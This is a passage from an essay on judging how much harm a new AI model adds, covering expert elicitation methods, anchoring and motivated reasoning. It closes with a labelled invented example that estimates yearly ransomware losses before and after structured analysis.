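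Intelligence agencies have long taught the "analysis of competing hypotheses". An analyst lists the possible explanations, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) tested the method on 50 intelligence analysts. Those who used it were no more accurate than the others, and their probabilities were less consistent. Averaging several analysts' estimates, after adjusting them to obey the rules of probability, improved accuracy much more. Analysis of competing hypotheses might also do little about an excess of capability evidence, because an analyst could count ten similar benchmarks as ten separate pieces of evidence.

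#### Structured group estimates

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction as the main features of the Delphi method. In IDEA, the variant SaferAI uses, experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons and estimate again. An organiser then combines their answers without requiring a consensus. A 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of individual estimates in 12 of 16 studies. The pilot paper also cites evidence that IDEA discussions improve accuracy.

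The pilot shows how such discussions can go wrong. Murray and colleagues split their experts into two groups. The table shows the experts' estimates of the gang's chance of success if the AI model could solve the second-hardest of the five tasks but not the hardest.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from about 18 percentage points to 25. Group A thought that a model able to solve such tasks would greatly help gangs with limited skills. Group B thought that hacking puzzles were too neat to represent real malware development. Five people are too few to show that discussion generally has this effect, but an organiser who had seen only Group A could easily have mistaken its agreement for accuracy.

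Running separate groups and then having them exchange reasons would reveal this kind of disagreement. It would also take more of experts' time, and SaferAI's later study already required weeks or months of it. Panels of simulated experts take less time, but their members may share the same errors if they all run on one AI model.

### False precision, new anchors and convenient discounts

One objection to these procedures is that multiplying several guesses gives a number that looks more exact than any of them. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also worried that extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy when data are poor. However, a developer that releases a model has already made a judgement about its risk, even if nobody has written it down. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people have to work with rough, contested probabilities whenever they can't avoid a choice.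 This justifies using rough numbers but not reporting them to three digits. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now, but say that publishing them helps experts see where they disagree.

Published numbers can also become anchors. If one team estimates 50 attacks a year, the next team may start from 50 and adjust too little. To limit this, new analysts could estimate only the one or two most influential factors without seeing the old values, which takes less work than building their own model from scratch.

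Motivated reasoning is harder to guard against, because a developer can always cite another unmeasured barrier to lower an alarming estimate. But never lowering the estimate would mean assuming that such barriers stop nobody. A better rule is to treat each reduction as a claim about a particular factor. For example, "Attackers lack practical skills" would be a row in the table, with a range, a rating and a test result that would remove it. The developer should choose the value before seeing the scores, and someone with no stake in the release should review it. A developer could still pick a favourable value for every row, but reviewers would have specific numbers to dispute.

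### An invented assessment, before and after

Suppose a developer is assessing how a new model would affect ransomware attacks on small companies. The model scores 60% on a hacking benchmark, twice its predecessor's score. With the old model available, about 200 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $100,000, so losses total $40 million a year.

In the first assessment, an analyst assumes that twice the score means twice the success rate and keeps every other input the same. The estimate doubles to $80 million.

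The developer then asks a second team to use the procedures. Before seeing the score, the team estimates the number of gangs, their attempts and the harm per success from last year's incident records, and gets the same central figures as before. It then divides an attack into four steps: getting in (20%), spreading through the network (50%), avoiding detection (50%) and encrypting the files (80%). The product of these probabilities is the original 4%.

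The benchmark mainly tests the step of getting in. In a small trial, the new model raises the chance of that step from 20% to 30%, but the team lowers this to 25% because it expects companies to use the model to fix flaws faster. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 5%. When the team considers the opposite, it realises that the model might also help attackers avoid detection, so it raises the top of its range to 10%. It also raises its estimate of the number of gangs to 250 because easier attacks may attract newcomers.

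| Factor | First assessment | Second assessment | 90% range | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 200 | 250 | 125–500 | Weak |
| Attempts per gang per year | 50 | 50 | 16–160 | Weak |
| Chance of success | 8% | 5% | 2.5–10% | Moderate |
| Harm per success | $100,000 | $100,000 | $50,000–$200,000 | Moderate |
| Total harm per year | $80 million | about $60 million | $12 million–$330 million | Weak |

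The range for the total assumes that the factors are independent and roughly lognormal. Under the same assumptions, there is about a one in eight chance that harm exceeds $200 million, and this probability may be more useful to the developer than the central estimate.

In the sensitivity analysis, moving attempts per gang from the bottom of its range to the top changes the total from $20 million to $200 million. Doing the same with any other factor changes it only from about $31 million to $125 million. The team therefore recommends paying for better incident records before running another hacking benchmark. It also commits to revising the estimate if attempts rise above 75 per gang, or if attackers in a realistic exercise succeed more than 8% of the time.

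Six months later, the improved records show that each gang is making attempts at a rate of 80 a year. The team has no new evidence about the other factors, so its central estimate rises to 250 × 80 × 5% × $100,000 = $100 million. This is higher than in the first assessment, although the model's benchmark score hasn't changed.
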